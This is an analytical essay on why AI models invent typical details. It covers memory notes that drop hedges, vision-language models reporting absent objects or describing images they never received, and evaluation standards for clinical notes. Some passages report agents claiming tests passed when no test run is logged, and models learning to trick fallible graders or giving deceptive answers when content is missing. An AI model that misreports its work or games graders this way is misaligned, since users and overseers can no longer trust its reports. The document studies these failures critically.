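A note can already be wrong when the system saves it. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim et al., 2026) gives the example of a user whose friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The system saves that ibuprofen is effective for headaches and omits an earlier warning that it can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. When the user later asks whether to take some, the system retrieves a general rule that was based on one event.

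Ha and colleagues also examined errors on LoCoMo, a test with long conversations, where the system should decline some questions because the conversation doesn't contain the answer. When it answered them anyway, they traced 97.7% of the errors to the writing of the notes. This figure is a share of the errors, not a measure of how often notes are wrong. Their method also makes a high share likely. They assigned each error to the first stage that failed, and counted retrieval as the failure when the system had the right evidence in its notes but did not find it. Retrieval can't fail in this way if the conversation contains no evidence. The figure still shows that most of these answers came from unsupported notes, but not whether the notes' content was typical. An unsupported note might add a typical detail, such as that a user with a new baby is tired, or simply get the baby's name wrong.

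A note can also become unsupported when the system shortens it. Suppose a colleague mentions a rumour that a supplier will close its Leeds office. If the note reads only "supplier closing Leeds office", it adds no new detail, but it drops the qualification that this is a rumour and presents it as fact. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) summarises earlier work in which 55% of the notes drawn from hearsay in conversations had lost such qualifications, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email.

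Kwon then tested whether a note's format makes a difference. Each of 60 claims appeared in two versions, one with the doubt in brackets after the claim and one with it in a separate labelled field, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model had to compress each version together with seven other notes to a total of 25 words, or 12 in a harsher condition. In a second reading, a model without access to the original judged whether the compressed text stated the claim as fact, included its qualification, or left the claim out. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 with 25 words were as follows.

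| Outcome after compression | Doubt in brackets | Doubt in a labelled field |
|---|---|---|
| Claim kept with its qualification | 21% | 44% |
| Claim stored as plain fact | 28% | 11% |
| Claim dropped | 52% | 45% |

Across both limits, the labelled field preserved the qualification about 15 percentage points more often, for both Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Padding the bracketed version until it was the longest note did not help, so the labelled version's greater length does not seem to explain the difference. The limits are extreme, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, and the comparison between formats is more informative.

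Losing a hedge differs from inventing a typical detail because the content comes from the conversation, and an unlikely rumour can lose its hedge as easily as a likely one. But the two errors can combine. A model writing a note might guess that a customer who asked about refunds was unhappy, and mark this as a guess. If the next compression removes the mark, the guess becomes an invented typical detail, and later answers will present it as something the customer said.

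### Logs and agents' reports of their own work

An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, can also invent typical details when it reports what it did. Reports on finished programming work usually include a statement that all tests passed, which is an invented typical detail in the strict sense if the agent's log contains no test run. A summary of a server failure could likewise include a restart by an engineer, a common remedy, when the log contains no restart.

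Neither Ha and colleagues nor Kwon measured whether models also invent typical details in other documents, reports and logs. The closest evidence is a pilot in which Kwon followed ten sessions from the source to the model's working note and then to the stored memory, to see where qualifications disappeared. An automatic check flagged a loss at the first step in nine of the ten sessions. But when Kwon read the notes by hand, nine of the ten still expressed some doubt, which suggested that most of the loss came later, though Kwon leaves the question open.

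Logs should be easier to study than photographs or consultations because they are already text, often in a fixed format, and a program can search them for a test run or a restart. To measure a false-report rate, researchers would need logs of tasks in which a usual step was skipped. They would also have to check that the logs are complete, because the agent may have run the tests without the system recording it.

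## Why do models fill gaps with typical content?

Models fill gaps with typical content largely because typical content is usually correct. Most finished programming tasks include a test run, so "all tests passed" is a good guess even when the log contains no test run. It is harder to explain why a model adds typical details that its source contradicts. Researchers have proposed several causes, but some of their experiments support these explanations less well than the papers suggest.

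### A good guess and a bad observation

Suppose that 90% of kitchens have a sink, and that the evidence in a photograph favours absence five to one. This means that such a picture is five times as likely if the kitchen has no sink as if it has one. Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplying odds:

odds of a sink, given the picture = odds beforehand × P(picture | sink) / P(picture | no sink) = 9 × 1/5 = 1.8

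A sink is still more likely than not, with odds of 1.8 to 1, or a probability of 64%. The same rule works against unusual objects. If one kitchen in a thousand contains a surfboard, and the evidence in a picture favours one being there by five to one, the probability of a surfboard is still only about 0.5%. A model that reasons this way will invent some sinks and miss some real surfboards, much as GPT-4o missed a train in an office.

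The example below uses made-up counts for 1,000 kitchens, chosen to match the odds above, to show why the sink is a good guess but a bad observation.

| | Picture seems to show no sink | Picture seems to show a sink |
|---|---|---|
| 900 kitchens with a sink | 135 | 765 |
| 100 kitchens without a sink | 75 | 25 |

Even among the 210 kitchens whose pictures seem to show no sink, 135 have one. The best guess is therefore "sink" every time, which is right for 900 of the 1,000 kitchens, while reporting how each picture looks is right for only 840. But always answering "sink" gives no information about the pictures, and it raises the false-report rate from 25% to 100%.

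The guess can also mislead a reader who knows that most kitchens have sinks. The reader will add "there is a sink" to that knowledge as if it were new evidence, so they count the same general knowledge twice.

For a language model, the corresponding calculation concerns the next word:

p(word | picture, prompt, text so far) ∝ p(word | prompt, text so far) × p(picture | word, prompt, text so far)

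The first factor on the right is the language prior, and the second is the evidence from the picture. A model that predicts captions well has to approximate their product, though it does not compute the two separately. Training to predict text therefore teaches a model to guess well, but the training objective does not distinguish a guess from an observation.

This explains invented sinks in blurred or cropped pictures better than invented sinks in clear ones. The evidence would have to favour absence by about 900 to one to push the probability of a sink below 1%, but a sharp photograph of the whole room could provide that. If a model still reports a sink, either the evidence was lost during processing or the model gave it too little weight.

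### Objects that usually appear together

Co-occurrence in the training data is the most obvious origin of a model's expectations. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a test called HalluScope to separate it from poor eyesight and from misleading questions. They scored how strongly two objects a and b go together with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

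Here p(a, b) is the share of pictures that contain both objects. The score is zero if the two appear together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they do so more often. For each picture, Khayatan and colleagues added up each candidate object's scores with all the objects present, then chose the absent candidate with the highest total. For a picture of a baseball game, this was a baseball cap. They also picked an unrelated absent object at random, in this case a statue.

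Each of their two sets has 3,000 pictures, and the figures below are from the one that uses MS-COCO's human-made object labels. The first two columns give false-report rates. The last gives the share of answers that accepted a question's assumption that the object was there, as with a question about the logo on the cap.

| Model | Unrelated absent object | Absent object that suits the scene | Question that assumes this object |
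|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.9% | 35.1% | 58.4% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 14.4% | 38.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.1% | 13.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.8% | 18.5% | 35.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.9% | 45.4% | 93.7% |

The models reported absent objects three to seven times as often when the objects suited the scene. This agrees with ORIC, which chose its objects differently.

Some of these errors may still come from misreading the image. In the baseball picture, the first object detector found a baseball cap, and a later check removed it from the list of objects present. Batters usually wear helmets, which look a lot like caps, so a model that reports a cap may have misread a helmet. The check may also have wrongly removed a cap that was there. Both problems are more likely with objects that suit a scene than with statues.

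The score also differs from typicality. A catcher's mask that appears in only one baseball picture in twenty, but in no other pictures, gets a high score because it is distinctive of baseball. The scores come from HalluScope's own pictures, so they do not show that the models learned these associations from their training data. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on data that differ only in how often kitchens contain sinks, and compare how often each copy invents a sink. None of the studies here did this.

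### Is the image encoder or the language model at fault?

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of a vision-language model causes the errors. They conclude that it is mainly the language decoder, because its predictions from text outweigh the information from the image encoder. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-13B is shown Snow White with six dwarfs and asked how many there are. It answers "seven", and gives the same answer without the picture.

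Their first experiment looked at the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong. For each question, they used the image encoder alone to measure how closely its representation of the picture matched the phrase "A photo of a [object]". In 83% of cases, this measurement correctly showed whether the object was present, so they conclude that the encoder had the right information and the language model didn't use it.

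The 83% is much weaker evidence than it seems. Ren and colleagues also report that the encoder found 98.33% of the objects that were present, and that 83.71% of its "present" verdicts were correct. Together, these figures imply that about 82% of LLaVA's failures were real objects it had missed, so calling every object present would have scored about 82%. The encoder correctly rejected only about 15% of the absent objects that LLaVA had falsely reported. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the encoder can recognise invented objects as absent. It also used POPE's random foils, which are absent objects that need not suit the scene.

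Vo and colleagues and Li, Zhou and colleagues provide better support for the conclusion. Both groups trained classifiers on models' internal representations and found that the evidence was often still there.

In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned to its answer with those that its language model assigned without the picture. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. On average, the picture changed the probabilities less when LLaVA was wrong (a divergence of 0.46) than when it was correct (1.20).

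That is expected if the language prior determines the answer, but it does not explain why the evidence was weak. In Bayes' rule, evidence that favours neither side leaves the odds unchanged. The two distributions would be similar if the object was tiny, if the encoder lost it, or if the language model did not use it.

Changing the suspected cause is more informative than measuring it. When Ren and colleagues partly cancelled the text-only prediction while the model was writing, accuracy on POPE rose by up to 6.45 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B. So the language prior contributes to these errors, at least in that model.

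But relying more on the picture does not always stop models from inventing details. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) reports that when researchers gave extra weight in training to the words that depend most on the image, the models named more of the objects that were present, but also more that were not.

One reason may be that a picture of a kitchen can make the word "sink" more likely even when no sink is visible. Because the invented sink depends on the picture, it would appear well grounded in a comparison with text-only output. A prompt such as "describe this image" does not mention kitchens, so the text-only prediction does not include this expectation, and cancelling that prediction cannot fully remove it.

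### Do longer descriptions drift away from the picture?

As a description gets longer, the model can rely increasingly on its own text. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, measured this in LLaVA-1.5-7B. At each word, they compared the model's predictions with and without the picture, keeping the preceding text the same. The difference was large for objects named early and dropped sharply after about the first fifth of the description. In a sample of 100, objects named after the first fifth were about ten times as likely to be invented as those named within it.

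Liu, Wen and colleagues conclude that growing reliance on the text causes the inventions. At least two other things could explain the pattern. Descriptions usually begin with the largest and clearest objects and get to the background later, so the later objects are also harder to see. The text also accumulates information from the picture. After "a small kitchen with a stove, a fridge and a", a model without the picture can predict the next words quite well, because the earlier words already describe the room. If removing the picture makes little difference at that point, this does not prove that the model has stopped using it.

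Another of their experiments deals with the second explanation to some extent. They asked the same model to describe any element of the image in one word or phrase, and looked at the probability it gave to each object from its earlier description. There was no earlier text to rely on. They then measured how well these probabilities separated real objects from invented ones. If one picks a real and an invented object at random, the real one had the higher probability 85% of the time, compared with 69% for the probabilities in the original description. (Chance would be 50%.)

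So the earlier text seems to weaken the model's ability to tell the two apart. However, the one-word request changes more than the text, because it also favours prominent objects, which are seldom invented. A cleaner test would keep the request and the object the same and vary only the number of accurate sentences before it.

### Questions that take an object for granted

The question "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" assumes that there is a cap. In HalluScope, all five models accepted such a premise more often than they reported the same object when asked directly whether it was there. The rate rose from 18.5% to 35.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 45.4% to 93.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

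Khayatan and colleagues suggest that the wording of a prompt can be an even stronger cause than co-occurrence. Their design cannot quite establish this, because every question with a false premise was about an object that suited the scene, such as the cap at the baseball game. None was about, say, the colour of a statue there. If models accepted the cap but rejected the statue, the premise would mainly be adding to an existing expectation. If they accepted both, the premise would be a separate cause.

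In ordinary conversation, people seldom ask about the logo on a cap unless they have seen a cap, so the question is decent evidence that there is a cap. A model goes wrong when it treats the question as proof even though the picture is available. The headings in a clinical note can have a similar effect.

Much of this seems to be a learned tendency rather than an inability to recognise what is in the picture. After Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 20,000 examples that favoured answers matching the picture, it rejected 83.5% of the false premises, up from 5.9%. It also became worse at confirming objects that were present (87.4%, down from 94.9%), so part of the gain may come from answering no more often.

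### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that training and scoring can reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I can't tell" both earn nothing. A model that assigns a 64% probability to a sink has an expected score of 0.64 points for answering "sink" and zero for "I can't tell." Under this scoring, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting doubt.

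If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above k/(1 + k). With a penalty of two points, the threshold is 67%, and below it the model would do better to admit that it can't tell. With or without a penalty, if the model does guess, the typical answer usually has the best chance of being right.

Developers have some direct evidence on this from removing the picture and keeping the question, so that any answer about the picture's contents is a guess. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI acknowledges that models may learn during training to "trick" fallible graders because success earns a high reward. To counter this, OpenAI deleted important content from some of GPT-5's training tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them.

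OpenAI then removed the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. GPT-5 gave a deceptive response in 9% of cases, compared with 87% for the earlier model o3. The lower rate fits the incentive explanation well, although the two models differ in many other ways. The test also closely resembled GPT-5's training tasks, so the 9% rate may not hold for other kinds of missing material.

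The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for the next two versions, separately for prompts with strict and lenient rules about answer format.

| Model | Strict rules | Lenient rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI partly blames the strict rules. An instruction such as "Only output an integer" prevents a model from pointing out that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction. That probably explains much of the gap between its two figures, but it does not explain the rise from 34.1% to 54% under lenient rules, or GPT-5.1's nearly equal rates under both sets of rules. The 9% for GPT-5 may not be directly comparable with these results, because the earlier card does not divide the prompts by strict and lenient rules.

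It is unclear whether later models do better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives no missing-image rate in its safety results, though it lists "poorer context-seeking when information may be missing" among the model's main weaknesses on health questions. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives no such rate in its vision, hallucination or deception results, and the contents list of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes no test of this kind.

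Anthropic ran a broader test on Claude Mythos Preview, with 500 prompts that refer to absent attachments or contain unfilled placeholders and another 500 that require tools the model does not have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for the model, reports that 84.8% of answers contained no invention. That figure may refer to the missing tools rather than the missing attachments, so it can't be reliably compared with OpenAI's.

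### Describing pictures that do not exist

In *Mirage*, the largest study of missing images, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (March 2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models without any picture. There were ten questions in each of 20 categories, ranging from chest X-rays to licence plates and floor plans. GPT-5 then judged whether the models admitted in each answer that the image was missing or expressed any uncertainty. Asadi and colleagues counted all other answers as "mirages".

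The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction common in evaluations, which tells a model to base its statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models, apparently because the instruction implies that there is an image.

These rates could be slightly too high, because the judge looked only for an admission that the picture was missing or a sign of doubt, so a vague answer with no visual details would also count as a mirage. The rates come from tests through the developers' programming interfaces, and models in the ordinary chat products detected the missing picture more often, unless the prompt contained a line such as "Number of attachments: 1".

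OpenAI's 9% for GPT-5 may be so much lower than Asadi and colleagues' 60% because OpenAI asked only about charts and had trained the model on similar tasks with missing content. Asadi and colleagues used many kinds of picture and averaged their result over several models.

Without a picture, the model has no visual evidence, so under Bayes' rule it is left with the probabilities it assigns from the question alone. Many of the invented details are typical. When asked what type of building a floor plan showed, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was a church and listed labels for the nave, chancel and font. Other details are specific without being typical, such as a Texas licence plate reading "BYR 3342" or a crowd of exactly 98 people. These resemble the invented patient names in clinical notes.

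Models can also score surprisingly well on standard tests without the images or videos. Asadi and colleagues gave four models only the questions from six well-known tests, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses, which the comparison does not subtract. For example, one of the tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that normally scored 70% on it would score about 50% by guessing at random, which is 71% of its usual accuracy.

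Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck cannot explain this result, so the questions and answer options must contain many clues. If the material used to train vision-language models has similar clues, those models can earn rewards without using the images, and Asadi and colleagues suspect that this is how the behavior arises. They did not test the idea by changing the training.

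They also compared mirages with open guessing. In one condition, they gave GPT-5.1 the questions without the images and didn't mention that the images were missing. In the other, they told it that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three tests when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions, it did better without the notice in 23 subject categories and worse in five.

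Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as if it had an image, and uses clues that it does not use when guessing. That is possible, but they compared only one model and one wording. A request for a "best guess" might just lead to less careful reasoning. Asking for a guess on questions that never had a picture would show whether the phrase lowers scores by itself. Whatever the reason, a scoring system that counts only correct answers would have rewarded GPT-5.1 for describing images it did not have.

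### Why were the invented medical images mostly abnormal?

Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly diagnosed diseases when asked about medical images it had not been given, though one might expect normal results if models fill gaps with what is usual. They told it that one image was attached, asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis, and repeated this 200 times for each of five types: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but it was much less common than all the diseases combined, which included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

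A plausible explanation is that a language model learns what is usual in text, which can differ from what is usual in the world. Most moles are harmless, and people rarely write about them. A text that describes a picture of one mole and gives a diagnosis is more likely to be a case report, a teaching example or an exam question. Those tend to feature disease, so melanoma is a fairly common diagnosis in them.

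This would also explain why invented findings in clinical notes tend instead to be negative. A routine note usually records what the doctor did not find, so "no masses found" is the expected phrase. Similarly, when Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to interpret a nonexistent chest X-ray and say whether there were any abnormal findings, it wrote a report in the standard format, with clear lungs and a heart of normal size.

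Asadi and colleagues did not test where the skew comes from, and it may have other causes. Asking for a "final diagnosis" may suggest that there is something to diagnose, just as a question about a logo suggests a cap. Developers may also have trained Gemini to err on the side of caution in medical matters. To test whether the expected text matters, one could ask the same model, again without an image, for a routine screening report and for a published case report. If it does matter, the screening report should be normal much more often than the case report.

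The difference between text and the world also matters outside medicine. Nearly every kitchen has a ceiling, but captions rarely mention it, while people often photograph and describe a cat in a sink because it is unusual. Counting objects in photographs therefore only roughly predicts what a model will invent.

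## Where does valid inference end and invention begin?

A source can support a detail without stating it. If a patient reports giving up cigarettes ten years ago, a model can write "former smoker" in the note even though nobody used those words. A good standard accepts inferences like this but rejects a report of normal heart findings when nobody examined the heart. Researchers often use standards that either reject everything unstated or accept whatever is usually true.

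### Why "not stated in the source" is a poor test

Summarizing involves paraphrasing, combining and drawing conclusions, so many correct sentences in a summary have no counterpart in the source. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) sorted 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5 and other language models. They found 61% to be explicitly supported, meaning that the document implies the sentence and also contains an equivalent for every event, relation and state in it. Another 13% were only implicitly supported. For example, one article reports that the American city of Eugene was given the 2021 athletics world championships without a bidding process, as Osaka was for 2007. A summary added that this was not the first time, which the article implies but never states. A rule against unstated content would count more than a sixth of the supported sentences as errors.

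A further 9% of the sentences need outside knowledge. An article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus mentions his six green jackets, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. To confirm this, a reader must know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. Ding and colleagues put such sentences in a separate class for statements implied by the document together with facts about the world, but not by the document alone. An invented sink does not belong there, because most kitchens having sinks does not imply that this one does. But a true addition, such as the year 2016 in the summary about the London mayoral race, would fall into the same class as the green jackets, so the class mixes interpretations of a document with additions to it.

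Clinical records need even more interpretation. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a test in which models work out diagnoses from emergency-department records, 57% of the diagnoses that a record supported did not appear in its text. This figure somewhat overstates the need for inference because the researchers looked only for exact words, so a record that mentions a "heart attack" would not count as stating "myocardial infarction".

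Some evaluators use a literal standard. The checking prompt in *AgenticSum* (2026) instructs a language model to treat any statement that requires inference, clinical reasoning or medical knowledge as "Not Entailed". This rule should catch an invented examination, but it would also reject a summary that describes a blood pressure of 180/110 as high.

### Textual entailment

The relation between a text and what one can infer from it is usually called textual entailment. In linguistics, one sentence entails another only if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. AI researchers adopted a looser definition for a series of competitions in the 2000s that tested whether programs could draw everyday inferences. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) reprints the guidelines, and in the 2006 version a text entails a claim if a person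 reading the text would typically infer that the claim is "most likely true". Annotators had to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. They could also assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a CEO.

That definition is useful for a search engine but too loose for descriptions. Anyone who reads "a small kitchen with a stove and a fridge" would infer that the kitchen most likely has a sink, so under this definition the text entails the sink. The story about John's visit to the doctor would also entail an examination. Even the CEO in the guidelines is a typical detail.

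Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), use a raffle to object to the words "most likely". If we read that John entered a raffle with a million tickets, he almost certainly lost, but the text does not entail that he did. They propose that a text entails a claim if a typical reader would be justified in inferring that the claim is true, not just probable. This excludes the raffle and perhaps the sink, but it leaves open how much evidence justifies an inference. They also make entailment relative to a group of readers, so a text can entail something for chemists but not for others. This suits the green jackets and also clinical notes, whose readers are mostly clinicians.

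### An evaluation that accepts reasonable inference

*Beyond Literal Summarization*, the April 2026 paper in which the rate of flagged content fell sharply, argues that literal standards penalise good clinical writing. It comes from the research team at Augnito, which sells medical documentation software. The team had a language model write a SOAP note for each of 100 anonymised consultation transcripts. An LLM judge then checked the notes under two sets of instructions. Under the literal set, it flagged anything the transcript did not explicitly state. Under the lenient set, it also accepted paraphrases and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and called a claim hallucinated only as a last resort. The team sorted claims into five tiers and put both paraphrases and drug names in the second.

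| Tier | In the transcript | In the note | Lenient verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| 2a. Paraphrase | Pain after every meal | Postprandial pain | Supported |
| 2b. Other name for a drug | Glucophage | Metformin | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning stomach pain, use of antacids | Likely peptic ulcer | Supported |
| 4. Speculation | No family history | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
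| 5. Contradiction | Patient denies drinking alcohol | An alcohol-related condition | Hallucinated |

The average hallucination rate was 35.2% under the literal instructions and 9.1% under the lenient ones, compared with 10.4% for human annotators. These figures average a score for each note, so they are probably shares of statements rather than of notes. The researchers conclude that the extra flags under the literal instructions mostly reflect a badly designed evaluation.

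Many of the literal judge's flags were mistaken. It rejected "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the transcript used the brand name Zestril. These are synonyms rather than inferences, and almost any sensible standard would accept them. The paper does not show how much of the drop comes from synonyms and how much from conclusions such as a diagnosis. The lenient judge could also look things up in medical reference databases, so the two judges differed in more than their instructions.

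The close match with the human rate is weaker support than it seems. If a judge flags nine statements in a hundred and a doctor flags ten different ones, their rates are similar but they agree on none. The paper gives no figures for agreement on individual statements or between annotators, and its acknowledgements mention only one doctor who checked notes by hand. Fox and colleagues also found that a reviewer's instructions alone can change such counts severalfold.

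A more basic problem is that typical details do not fit clearly into any of the five tiers. Tier 4 is for claims with no inferential basis, but an invented typical detail always has some basis, because it is usually true. (The example for tier 4 is really a contradiction.) A judge looking for a reasonable inference can therefore find one. In the paper's worked example, the lenient judge accepted "consider GI referral if symptoms persist", meaning a referral to a stomach specialist. The doctor had not mentioned a referral, but clinical guidelines recommend one. This is the same kind of addition as the advice to call back if a rash spreads. Readers of the plan section will think the doctor decided on the referral.

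The sample note also gives the patient's age as 54 and their smoking history as 15 pack-years. The age is not in the transcript, but it could come from the patient's record, or the researchers could have removed it when they anonymised the text. A pack-year means smoking one pack of cigarettes a day for a year. The patient said they had smoked for about fifteen years but not how much, so the figure assumes a pack a day.

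### Should stock phrases count as supported?

The most doubtful of the lenient instructions required the judge to accept standard summary statements such as "in no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs (pulse, blood pressure, temperature and so on) were normal.

There is a reasonable case for inferring "alert" and "in no acute distress" from a transcript. Doctors write "in no acute distress" about nearly every patient who does not look seriously ill, and their colleagues know it. A doctor who saw a patient gasping or doubled up would probably mention it, so an unremarkable conversation is some evidence for the phrase. In the sample consultation, the patient answers many questions clearly, which supports "alert". The doctor who signs the note has seen the patient and can delete the phrase if it is wrong. The researchers also warn that developers who penalise valid clinical inference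 may get notes that match the transcript but leave out what clinicians need.

The case against writing "in no acute distress" is that the phrase reports how a patient looked, which a model cannot learn from normal vital signs. A person in severe pain can have a normal pulse and blood pressure. The error could matter if the patient collapses that evening and a colleague checks the note for warning signs. The colleague will read the phrase as the doctor's observation, although the model wrote it because notes usually include it.

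The sample consultation does not meet the rule's condition. The judge accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs, and the patient had come about pain that was "pretty bad". The judge apparently assumed the vital signs were normal because they usually are in such patients, and so used one typical detail to justify another.

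The limits of the rule are also unclear. Under another instruction, the judge must flag any procedure that the transcript does not mention, so "chest clear" should count as a hallucination if nobody listened to the chest. But "chest clear" is also a stock phrase, and the judge must accept any claim it recognises as a standard summary.

For notes written from a transcript alone, the case against stating that the patient was not in distress seems stronger. A reader who knows the convention can already assume this of an ordinary patient. The statement adds only the claim that the doctor looked and found no distress, which the transcript does not support. If the doctor said that the patient looked comfortable, the note can report that.

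### Two tests

Two questions separate inference from invention better than whether the source states a detail. The first, the evidence test, is whether this source makes the detail more likely in this case or the model would write the same words for any case of that kind. The second, the wording test, is whether the description presents a conclusion as a conclusion or as an observation. Neither test is necessary when a statement follows from the source with certainty. For example, "The clinician did not touch the rash" is a valid inference about a telephone call, even though it is true of every telephone call about a rash.

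The evidence test adapts an idea from Glickman and Dagan (2005), in *A Probabilistic Setting and Lexical Cooccurrence Model for Textual Entailment*. In their definition, a text entails a claim if it raises the claim's probability:

P(claim | text) > P(claim)

They add that most applications also need the probability on the left to be high. The raffle shows why a high probability is not enough, since John's chance of losing is the same as that of anyone else with a ticket. But the sink in the kitchen still passes, because a text about a kitchen makes a sink more likely than a text about nothing in particular. A test for descriptions therefore has to compare the case with others of its kind:

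P(detail | source) > P(detail | kind of case)

Suppose again that 90% of kitchens have a sink. A photograph shows one wall of cupboards, which is equally likely in kitchens with and without a sink. The probability stays at 90%, so the sink fails the test, although it is probably somewhere in the room. Now suppose the edge of the picture shows a draining board, which is eleven times as likely in a kitchen with a sink as in one without. The odds rise from 9:1 to 99:1, and the sink passes. Under the wording test, a caption should still say that there is probably a sink outside the picture.

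The diagnosis in Augnito's sample note passes the evidence test easily. The patient has burning pain after meals and at night, has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months, and has a father who had ulcers. The doctor orders a test for a bacterium that can cause them. These facts make an ulcer much more likely than in other patients with stomach pain. The wording is less satisfactory, because the sample note lists "peptic ulcer disease" without the "likely" that precedes it in the paper's table of tiers. Since the diagnosis appears under "assessment", readers will recognise it as a judgement, but they will think it is the doctor's. The doctor named no disease and said that tests were necessary. "Possible peptic ulcer, tests ordered" would be a fair conclusion from the conversation.

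Whether a model can validly turn "yesterday" into a date depends on whether it has the date of the visit. If the record dates the visit to August 10, a pain that began yesterday began on August 9, and no test is necessary. But the scribes that Fox and colleagues audited had no such record and counted back from the day of playback. Nothing in the recording makes the resulting date more likely for this patient, so it fails the evidence test. It also fails the wording test, because "onset August 9, 2026" reads as if the patient had given the date. "Pain began the day before the visit" avoids both problems.

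Normal examinations show why both tests are necessary. If nobody examined the heart, "heart sounds normal" fails both, like the examinations that scribes reported for telephone calls. If the doctor listens to the chest and says "that all sounds fine", "chest clear" is a paraphrase. The case is harder when the doctor says "let me listen to your chest" and then changes the subject. Glickman and Dagan point out that what people choose to mention is also evidence. Most people whose father was born in Italy were born there too, but when a writer mentions the father's birthplace, the person was usually born elsewhere. Their only evidence for this is a web search. Similarly, a doctor who heard crackling in the lungs would probably have said so. The silence makes a normal finding more likely, so "chest clear" passes the evidence test. It still fails the wording test, because nobody reported a finding.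 "Doctor listened to the chest and mentioned no abnormality" would pass.

Some evaluators already record part of the distinction between inference and invention. Abridge, the scribe vendor, rates how well the transcript supports each claim in a note, with separate categories for direct support and reasonable inference from the circumstances. These ratings help the company evaluate its notes, but a reader needs the note itself to show which claims are inferred. Bahamonde (2026) similarly argues in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* that hallucinations blur the lines between what somebody observed, inferred and verified.

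### Objections and hard cases

The result of the evidence test depends on how the evaluator defines the kind of case. A stove makes a sink more likely than in rooms in general, but hardly more likely than in other kitchens. If the kind is defined narrowly enough, no inference passes. For example, an ulcer is already a typical diagnosis among patients with burning pain, daily ibuprofen and a family history of ulcers, so those facts would no longer count as evidence for it. A workable rule is to use the label that the reader already has, such as "kitchen" or "telephone call about a rash", because readers can supply whatever is usual under that label and need the description for the rest. The choice of label is still somewhat arbitrary, and two evaluators who chose different labels would get different counts.

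Family relationships in everyday conversations are harder to judge. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) had people mark unsupported content in summaries by GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B. About 38% of the errors were "circumstantial inferences", plausible claims with only indirect evidence. In one chat, Greg calls Betsy "honey" and asks her to pick up Johnny, and Betsy answers that Tuesdays are Greg's days at the kindergarten. GPT-4 called Johnny "their son". Johnny could be a stepson or a nephew, but the chat strongly suggests that Greg and Betsy are his parents.

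Another summary in the same category called Peyton the daughter of Cameron. In the lines Ferracane and colleagues quote, Peyton keeps asking for a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home". Cameron could just as well be calling a partner "Honey", and nothing in these lines shows that Peyton is female. This inference relies much more on assumptions about who usually asks whom for video games. A single category for plausible inferences therefore groups together inferences supported by very different amounts of evidence.

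The consequences of an inference also matter. Ferracane and colleagues note that inferring diabetes from a conversation about blood sugar is more serious than inferring a family tie. The same probability might be high enough to justify writing "their son" but not a diagnosis that will stay in a patient's record for years.

One sentence can contain both a valid inference and an invention. Suppose a log shows that a server shut down at 02:10 and started again a minute later. "The server restarted" follows from this. "An engineer restarted the server" adds a common cause, but a power cut could also have caused the restart. An evaluator who judges the whole sentence has to call it right or wrong, so it is better to judge the restart and its cause separately.

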